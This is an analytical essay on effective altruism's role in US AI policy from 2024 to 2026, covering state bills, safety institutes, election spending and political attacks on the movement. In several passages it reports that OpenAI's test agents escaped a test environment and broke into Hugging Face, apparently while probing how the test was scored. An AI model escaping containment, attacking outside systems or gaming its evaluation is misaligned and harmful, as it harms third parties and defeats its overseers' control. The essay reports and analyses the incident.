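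A harsher critic posted *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* on the EA Forum in late 2025. The author compared the movement's changing dates for AGI with Elon Musk's yearly promises of self-driving cars, and asked what had happened to "that GiveWell rigour". The post cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. It also cited Ord's calculation that achieving another leap as large as those between GPT models through reinforcement learning alone would take a million times as much computation.

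Commenters replied that an expert who calls something unlikely may still give it a 10% chance, which is enough to justify the movement's spending. Others objected that money for AI safety can do harm as well as good. If AGI is far off, a campaign to pause AI could needlessly delay useful medicines, and a policy of racing China would be dangerous whenever AGI arrives. The forecast therefore matters even to people who would act on a 10% chance, because it affects which actions are worth their risks.

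The author's broader case looked weaker a year later. The post said that generative AI had little practical use for businesses, but by October 2026 AI companies were taking in revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year, more than five times the rate a year earlier by Todd's estimate. Rising sales do not rule out a bubble, since investors can overpay for a company that is growing quickly. Ord's warning also still partly holds, because companies now use most of their training computation for reinforcement learning and can no longer increase that part much faster than total training computation.

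### Forecasts against the record

Some of these predictions can already be checked, and forecasters most clearly underestimated progress in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 a model called GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Todd was more optimistic than most people, but AI reached this level about four years earlier than he expected.

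*AI 2027* predicted that AI would become capable of hacking later than it did. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team discovers in January 2027 that a model might be able to escape and break into other computers. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would still struggle in 2026 with video games it had not played before, but one of Anthropic's models has since finished *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours using only the images on the screen.

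The scenario overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. In the scenario, AI makes progress on algorithms 50% faster in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now estimate that programmers at AI companies are about twice as productive as they would be without AI, but doubling coding speed accelerates research by much less. The authors graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that, on the things they could measure, progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as in the scenario.

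A superhuman coder in March 2027 also looks unlikely. The forecast was that AI would by then succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people years. This 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes in March 2025 to about three hours in September 2026, doubling every five months, close to the rate Lifland and Jurkovic assumed. To reach two years by March, it would have to double about every 18 days. Most of the error came from the acceleration they added to the basic trend.

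In March 2025, Amodei made the bolder prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six months. When the six months were up, he said this was true of many teams at Anthropic and some of its customers, but it was not true of code in general.

Nobody can yet judge the most important forecasts. AI has solved famous mathematical problems but still cannot do most jobs, which fits both Todd's account and Narayanan and Kapoor's. Karnofsky's 10% chance by 2036, Cotra's 2040 and the institute's 2050 all remain possible. Todd's claim that progress must either slow or become self-reinforcing around 2030 is easier to test than these. If the 80% horizon has not reached a month of work by early 2030, it will have grown more slowly than even the older trend, and the case for AGI within a few years will be much weaker.

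## 2024 and 2025: State bills, safety institutes and a new administration

Until 2024, people close to effective altruism had influenced AI policy mainly as advisers, by writing reports, briefing officials and drafting parts of Biden's executive order. That year some of them helped write a California bill, SB 1047, and had to win votes for it in public. Its author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had attended "A.I. salons" where young researchers and activists discussed the technology's future. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an openly partisan account that relies mostly on anonymous supporters, that a former girlfriend of his had explained AI risk to Wiener.

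Three organisations sponsored the bill, SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the political arm of Dan Hendrycks's centre, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Encode Justice was a youth group that began in 2020 with a campaign against using algorithms in bail decisions. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group with no tie to the movement, wanted the state to build a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for academics and others who could not afford their own. Wiener put the cluster and the safety rules into one bill.

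### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to anyone who spent over $10 million on further training of such a model. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered similar damage by an AI acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same would have committed a serious crime.

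Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that explained how it would test for these dangers. Before release, it had to run the tests and record enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an independent auditor would check each developer every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

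The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes a spring 2024 version with no cost threshold. At the rate Ajeya Cotra assumed in 2020, the price of 10²⁶ operations would fall tenfold in about eight years, so a threshold based only on computation would eventually have covered universities and small companies.

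Wiener made larger concessions in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency under a nine-member board. He limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, so the state could no longer fine a company just for having a poor safety plan. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, this last change probably made the bill less rigorous but easier for companies to interpret, since courts have applied that standard for hundreds of years.

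Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury for false safety statements. Some critics had claimed that an honest mistake could send a developer to jail, and one had accused the proposed regulator of planning to lock people up for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. Anthropic had asked for changes and got many of them. Fortune (2024) reported that Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, though he still worried about broad enforcement and heavy reporting duties.

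Many objections concerned open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and alter. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing such models, and that safety researchers depend on them. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. That shutdown rule covered only copies the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to recall a published model. But developers would have had to take reasonable care that other people's altered copies would not cause a disaster, and a cautious company might have decided that the only safe course was not to publish.

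Both houses passed the bill by large majorities at the end of August. Alexander cites a poll in which Californians favoured it by 62% to 25%, with wording that supporters and opponents had agreed on. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might have to regulate alone if Congress did nothing. He objected to regulating models by their size. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

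Alexander did not believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill because it left small models alone. He wrote that nobody had opposed it for that reason, and pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who had donated to Newsom's defence against a recall election and reportedly lobbied for a veto. Alexander had no evidence that Conway caused the veto, and conceded that he did not fully understand Conway's motives. He was also wrong that nobody shared Newsom's objection. A year later, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said that they had always thought small developers could build risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Their larger members would have gained if regulation also covered small developers, but DeepSeek had by then shown that a strong model could cost much less than $100 million to train.

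Newsom's other argument, that regulation should focus on risky uses of AI, applies better to hiring software than to the dangers Wiener had in mind. A state can regulate how hospitals and employers use AI, but a terrorist trying to make a pathogen is unlikely to follow its rules. That misuse is easier to prevent by regulating the company that trains the model.

After the veto, the bill's supporters debated whether to find new allies. Robert Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about extinction should back a broad bill that also addressed the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, urged them not to ally with people who simply disliked AI. He suggested breaking the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules.

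### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was close to what Ball had suggested, except that its audit requirement was dropped. Newsom had asked a group of experts, led by Li and two others, to recommend a policy, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state confidential summaries about models they use only internally. Employees who assess these risks can report a serious danger without losing their jobs. The bill also kept the plan for CalCompute.

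The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls this "a very light-touch approach" and lists what legislators removed to reduce opposition: independent audits, protection for whistleblowers who work as contractors, and the attorney general's power to change which companies the law covers. Legislators also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

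New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The three bills compare as follows:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training such models |
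| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of disaster | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The agreed version has no ban on release and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It keeps the 72-hour deadline and creates a state office to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

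Anthropic supported SB 53 and told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and other leading companies already did. Formalising existing practice is the law's main strength, because a company can no longer quietly break a promise it has published. It is also the law's main limit, because the company writes the promise and may weaken it later if it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so a company might not have to report agents that escape and attack another firm's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

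SB 53's supporters included the AI Futures Project, Redwood Research and other AI safety groups, but also the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media, several parents' organisations and the University of California. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53. They were joined by a new third sponsor, the Secure AI Project, co-founded by Nick Beckstead, who had run Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. People from the effective altruism movement were therefore still close to the drafting, but they had many more allies than in the first months of SB 1047.

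### Disputes at the standards agency

The US AI Safety Institute was hiring while California debated SB 1047. The Biden administration had placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which specialises in measurement. In March 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute.

That month VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source said the agency had rushed his hiring. The story relied on at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. Ars Technica, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Feds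 Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, treated the objections as rumours and called the report controversial.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced in April that Christiano would be the institute's head of AI safety. He had links to the effective altruism movement through Open Philanthropy, which had funded his research organisation. He was also among the best-qualified people available. He had led the work on training AI from people's ratings of its behaviour, which became a standard method for making chatbots useful. Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, called him "extremely qualified" for the tests of chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order required. But Kaushik understood why scientists used to measuring things might be uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks, and said that losing those scientists would be a shame.

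Members of Congress had already questioned how the institute chose its partners. In December 2023 leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about research grants it planned to make without announcing a competition. They did not name the recipients, but two unnamed people told Politico that one was RAND (*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*). The committee also cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that had not been through academic peer review.

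The committee had a good case on procedure. A new institute with little money needed outside help, and few organisations knew how to test advanced models. But an open competition would have shown whether RAND was the best choice and protected it from suspicion that it got the grant through its connections.

### A new administration and a new vocabulary

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered his advisers to write a plan for American dominance in AI. At a summit in Paris in February, Vice-President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week.

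In June the US institute dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, but he told the centre to keep testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It remained the companies' main contact in government for such tests and was also given the job of assessing Chinese models. It lost most of its earlier interest in fairness and discrimination, so the concerns closest to effective altruism survived the change of government better than those of the movement's critics did.

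Advocates adapted to this. In March 2025 Hendrycks, who in 2023 had called for AI to be treated like pandemics and nuclear war, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a country close to building superintelligence would frighten its rivals, who would expect either to be dominated or to suffer when its makers lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres, and the threat of sabotage would deter any government from rushing ahead. They compared this standoff to nuclear deterrence, and also recommended that the United States make more of its own chips.

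Anthropic likewise advised the White House to tighten controls on chip exports and to test models for national security risks. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled *Winning the Race*, called for such tests and for research on how AI models work and how to control them. Dean Ball, by then a White House adviser, helped write it.

The new vocabulary helped advocates get a hearing from officials who would have ignored a warning about extinction. But an advocate who defends safety tests as a way to beat China has a weak reply when an official decides that skipping them would be faster. Vance had drawn a similar conclusion from *AI 2027* in May, when he doubted that America could risk a pause.

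### The attempt to block state laws

Technology companies and their investors complained that 50 states could write 50 different laws on AI. In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214. When a federal law overrides state laws, which lawyers call preemption, it usually replaces them with federal rules, but the moratorium would not have created any.

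For people who expected AGI within a few years, a ten-year moratorium on new state AI rules could have covered the whole period that mattered. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that the moratorium was too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other safety groups lobbied against the moratorium.

Most of the opposition came from people with no connection to effective altruism. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and more than 260 state legislators signed letters against the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors objected that it took away their states' powers. Unions, children's charities, musicians, and conservatives such as Steve Bannon campaigned against it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill, said she had not known the moratorium was in it and would otherwise have voted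 no.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the measure by tying it to federal money for broadband. He and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws that protect children and artists. Her state had recently passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day because she thought the exemptions too weak, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

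The result was harder to achieve than that margin suggests, because many senators joined the majority only after the deal had collapsed. The decisive break came over concerns about children and musicians, and the governors cared about their own authority. Safety groups supplied arguments and helped organise the opposition, but the moratorium would probably have failed without them, and it might well have passed if they had been its only opponents.

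Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed again. In an executive order on 11 December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the other state laws would remain in force unless a court struck them down.

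### Sacks and Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was deeply afraid of it. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

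Amodei answered a week later in a public statement. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to hurt them. He also listed examples of common ground with the administration, including praise for the AI Action Plan and a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, and noted that the Senate had rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

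Sacks's claim about who was responsible does not fit the history of these bills. Wiener and three advocacy groups wrote SB 1047, and Anthropic's main contribution was to get it weakened. Most state AI bills dealt with issues like deepfakes and chatbots for children, and Anthropic had no special part in those. Sacks could more reasonably have complained about access, because Anthropic had hired several of Biden's officials, including Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director.

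Amodei answered the charge about start-ups with these figures, but they have little bearing on Anthropic's large competitors. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic had argued that without the law, competition would increasingly tempt companies to cut their safety work and publish less about it. Such a rule would appeal both to a company that sincerely feared a race and to one that had already paid for its safety programme and wanted its rivals to pay for theirs.

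## 2026: Election money and the White House campaign against effective altruism

In 2026, AI company leaders and investors took the argument over regulation to voters, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) traced the money through federal records. The first large AI super PAC, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in the company. These donors wanted light federal rules. A rival network, Public First, followed some months later and backed candidates who favoured stricter rules. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, run it.

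Public First's reliance on Anthropic's money is more complicated than its critics suggest. Dario Amodei gave $1 million himself. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. This limits what the company paid for directly, but a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for advertisements.

### The race in New York

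The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress from Manhattan. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, which adds up to slightly more than Sledge's figure. Bores lost the primary in June.

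The industry's spending does not explain his defeat well, because his supporters spent nearly twice as much. As in Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign, donors worried about catastrophe spent heavily on a candidate who lost a Democratic primary.

Leading the Future's victories cost it donations. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million, having given the same amount earlier in the year. Ron Conway, an investor who had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, was the group's only named Democratic donor, and his spokesperson said in October that he would not give again. Both networks also became wary of close races. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked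 data centres.

### Two campaigns with one origin

Other groups tried to organise the public. Humans First grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks's organisation, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). In March it brought together dozens of New Yorkers with different political views in a church hall. One organiser was Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, came from the pro-Trump side.

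A month later Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. She said the earlier version had failed because left and right operate so differently. In May, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release.

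Some of Trump's allies suspected that donors had repackaged their own agenda to appeal to conservatives. Kremer answered that Humans First had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she joined, that Dustin Moskovitz had not funded the centre for several years, and that she had taken no money from him. She addressed the group's current funding but did not rebut her critics' account of its origin. An organisation that received early money from Open Philanthropy did create the project she inherited.

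One of those critics, a conservative group called the Bull Moose Project, claimed that the movement had spent $5.9 billion in six years. The Examiner presented this as money for influencing the debate about AI, but the total is a poor measure of AI spending because it included left-leaning political causes and charitable grants in general. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder, had put only about an eighth of its grants into AI by 2023.

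The Irreplaceable campaign, launched on 28 August, appealed to students. Its organisers wanted AI development paused and the technology put under public control, and they planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, a hostile article on a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the campaign offered organisers $2,000 a week and named no donors. Ornstein was the campaign's strategist while also working for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship said Irreplaceable had come from the centre.

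The centre thus backed both a group for Trump's supporters and a group led by veterans of the climate movement. Campaigners often tailor a message to different audiences, and the people who signed or marched may have been sincere. But anyone deciding whether to join would reasonably want to know who had started the group and who paid for it, and Irreplaceable's public pages did not list its funders.

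### From Hugging Face to Amodei's essay

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, and METR later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

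On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode helped to organise it. Encode had sponsored both of Scott Wiener's AI bills in California.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 9 September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and said that researchers at his company thought AI might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Three days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the government and the companies to coordinate so that development would not outrun their ability to control it. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk broadly agreed with him.

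### The slogan and the memo

Scribner reported that Trump called fears about AI a hoax and told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over". In the same week, the Defense Department posted a picture of Trump saluting with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology he found "pretty dystopian".

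*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, Semafor, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. David Sacks revived the term "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he had used in 2025 for what Roytburg (2025) summarised as an alleged $1 billion plot. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir and a Trump ally, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. According to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), he wrote that in both, a small enlightened group claims special knowledge of the future and concludes that it must restrain everyone else for their own good.

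Sankar had a fair reason to distrust Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, because outsiders could not check the conversations behind it. But the comparison fails for the events of 2026, because anyone could read about what OpenAI's agents had done. The people asking for restraint were also not a vanguard bypassing the public, since large majorities of Americans had told pollsters for three years that they wanted slower development or stricter rules.

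A memo attacking the movement then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. AFP later called it "a White House memo", which gives it more official standing than the evidence supports. The memo was opposition research written for Trump to read.

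The author claimed that effective altruists had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The author named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and called their personal ties "the Anthropic knot". The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without connecting Amodei to any of them.

Some of this distorts a disagreement. Effective altruists in Singer's tradition count a stranger abroad as equal to a neighbour, not as more important. Someone who believes that citizens owe more to one another than to foreigners can reject that view without misrepresenting it. The claim about Amodei is also exaggerated. He signed the Giving What We Can pledge early and had friends in the movement, but Toby Ord, William MacAskill and the founders of GiveWell started the organisations that the movement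 grew out of.

The timing suggests why the administration targeted effective altruism. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that officials feared losing ground to China and a fall in share prices if AI development slowed. In her account, they could discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it turned into law by attacking an unfamiliar movement. The movement was easy to caricature because about 70% of its members lean left and most are young, white, male and highly educated. Anthropic had also angered the Defense Department in February by refusing to lift limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that act without human intervention.

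The attacks do not appear to have reassured the public about AI. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Forlini writes that hostility to AI had grown since the campaign began, though one poll is not enough to distinguish the effect of the slogans from the effects of the hacking and the resignation.

### The split among Trump's aides

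Officials who shared a view of effective altruism still differed over AI policy. Earlier in the year, a White House team had spent months preparing an executive order that would have required an extended government review of AI models. In May, Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap it in a last-minute call, according to sources cited in an article in Mint. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were surprised and unhappy. Bessent feared that cyberattacks using AI could cause havoc in the banking system.

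Bessent wanted more oversight because he was responsible for the banks. The effective altruism movement played no part in that reason or in his career. Kremer and Bannon asked for something similar in their letter the same month, so Trump was hearing the case for reviewing models from both his cabinet and his most loyal supporters.

Sacks won that dispute, but by June he was stepping back from daily involvement and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Influence was passing to a wider group that included the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

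Officials also distrusted Anthropic partly for personal and partisan reasons. They thought the company employed too many Democrats and former Biden staff. When Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, the White House advised against it. One senior official told Curi and Caputo that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

### The Stanford Review's chain of links

In October The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed version of the charge that effective altruists had engineered the summer's events. The article described a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government slowdown, and looked for ties between the movement and the people involved in each event. The table sorts those ties into the four kinds of link set out at the start, and attributes the biographical details to the Review.

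| Event | Tie that the Review reports | Kind of link | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills by Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, 23 July | Anthropic ranks second and first among their campaign contributors | Funding | The money comes from people connected with a company, not from an EA donor |
| "Pacing the Frontier": Page Hedley of Guidelight | EA Forum account, a talk at EA Global in 2016, a job at Longview Philanthropy | Employment and participation | A real tie to the movement, but no evidence of a plan |
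| "Pacing the Frontier": Steven Adler of Guidelight | Work at the Roots of Progress Institute, a gift to a committee funded mainly by Public First | Employment and funding | The institute is not an EA organisation |
| "Pacing the Frontier": Encode | Money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | Funding | The Review misdescribes the second donor |
| The METR and Redwood report, 26 August | Forum accounts, past jobs, grants, a marriage, a former relationship | Employment, funding and acquaintance | Strong ties, but no sign that they altered the findings |
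| Coxon's resignation | An interview and early reposts timed closely to his announcement | None of the four | Some evidence of planned publicity |
| Amodei's essay | A former roommate who founded METR's parent organisation | Acquaintance | Rivals with no such tie also endorsed it |

Several details are wrong or misleading. Federal law bars companies from donating to candidates for Congress, so a ranking that lists "Anthropic" totals donations from its employees and from any political committee they fund. The Review also counts Obernolte's bill as part of the response to the hacking, although it reports that he introduced an amended version of an existing bill.

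Jason Crawford, whom the Review calls a "fellow effective altruist", founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote faster technological progress, which makes it an unlikely place to train for a campaign to slow technology down. Jaan Tallinn was one of several founders of the Future of Life Institute, and the largest known gift to the institute came from Vitalik Buterin. The Review mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley started at Longview. Hedley and Adler had also both worked for OpenAI, which explains more directly how they knew people at AI companies.

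The Review says that over 1,200 agents "colluded to escape", but METR counted about 700 in the attack itself. The Review also calls the break-in a "standalone" incident, while Curi and Caputo refer to a series of hacks of outside companies by AI agents.

Many true connections remain after these mistakes are corrected. METR and Redwood employ many people from the movement, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, had spent years at Open Philanthropy. But AI safety is a small field, so such connections would exist whether or not anyone had coordinated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two organisations in the field would share a personal tie 90% of the time if they acted separately and 99% of the time if they worked to a common plan. Finding a tie would then raise the odds of a common plan by only 10%. For the same reason, a longer list of friendships adds little evidence of coordination.

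The same method would implicate the Review itself. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper, gave money to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and co-founded Palantir, where Sankar works. These ties do not show that the Review takes instructions from Yudkowsky or Palantir.

Much stronger evidence would include messages from before July that set out the order of events, a grant that paid for a particular step, drafts of a bill or letter that the groups exchanged before making separate announcements, or testimony from a participant. Any of these would be unlikely unless people had worked together.

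Coxon's resignation comes closest. He posted his statement from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers, 18 minutes after The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him. Within 15 minutes three accounts had shared the post, including those of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. Coxon had clearly spoken to the newspaper beforehand, and Calvin and Kokotajlo may also have known in advance, though they could have read the interview and looked for his account. People who resign in protest often arrange publicity first, and doing so would not connect Coxon to the employees' letter or to Amodei's essay.

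The Review also calls the effort premeditated, which would require a plan that predates the hacking. No one has produced evidence that the movement expected OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, or that it caused the attack. A looser version of the accusation is more plausible, because some people in the movement do intend to make use of a crisis. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argued in November that campaigners should draft laws now so that they are ready when the next frightening incident, or "warning shot", makes politicians willing to act. But he gave this advice publicly, and lobbyists of every kind prepare for such moments.

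Safety groups also cooperate less fully than the Review implies. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have written the strictest state rules on advanced AI into federal law in exchange for overriding many state laws. Prominent safety groups opposed it, and one with ties to Public First paid for advertisements against Trahan. This opposition would be surprising if Obernolte were part of their network.

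### Replies from the movement and Anthropic

Peter Singer at first took the Defense Department's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He cited GiveWell's estimate that the $2.6 billion its donors have given to recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives, or about $7,600 per life. Singer thought the memo's author overstated his importance by calling him the movement's philosophical authority. He also complained that the memo quoted his most controversial opinions on unrelated subjects without giving his reasons or showing that these opinions had influenced anyone.

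Singer also defended the movement by citing the 2024 EA Survey, which he slightly misread. He wrote that 61% of respondents would spend the movement's resources on present suffering and only 35% favoured long-term causes. Those percentages are the average shares of resources that respondents assigned to each. His general point holds, since respondents on average wanted most of the resources to help people and animals alive now.

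His position on AI does not fit neatly into the administration's account. He has often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction, but he now thinks controlling AI is an immediate problem even if the worst outcome falls well short of extinction. He fears that Trump will turn it into a partisan issue, as he did with climate change, and make international cooperation impossible.

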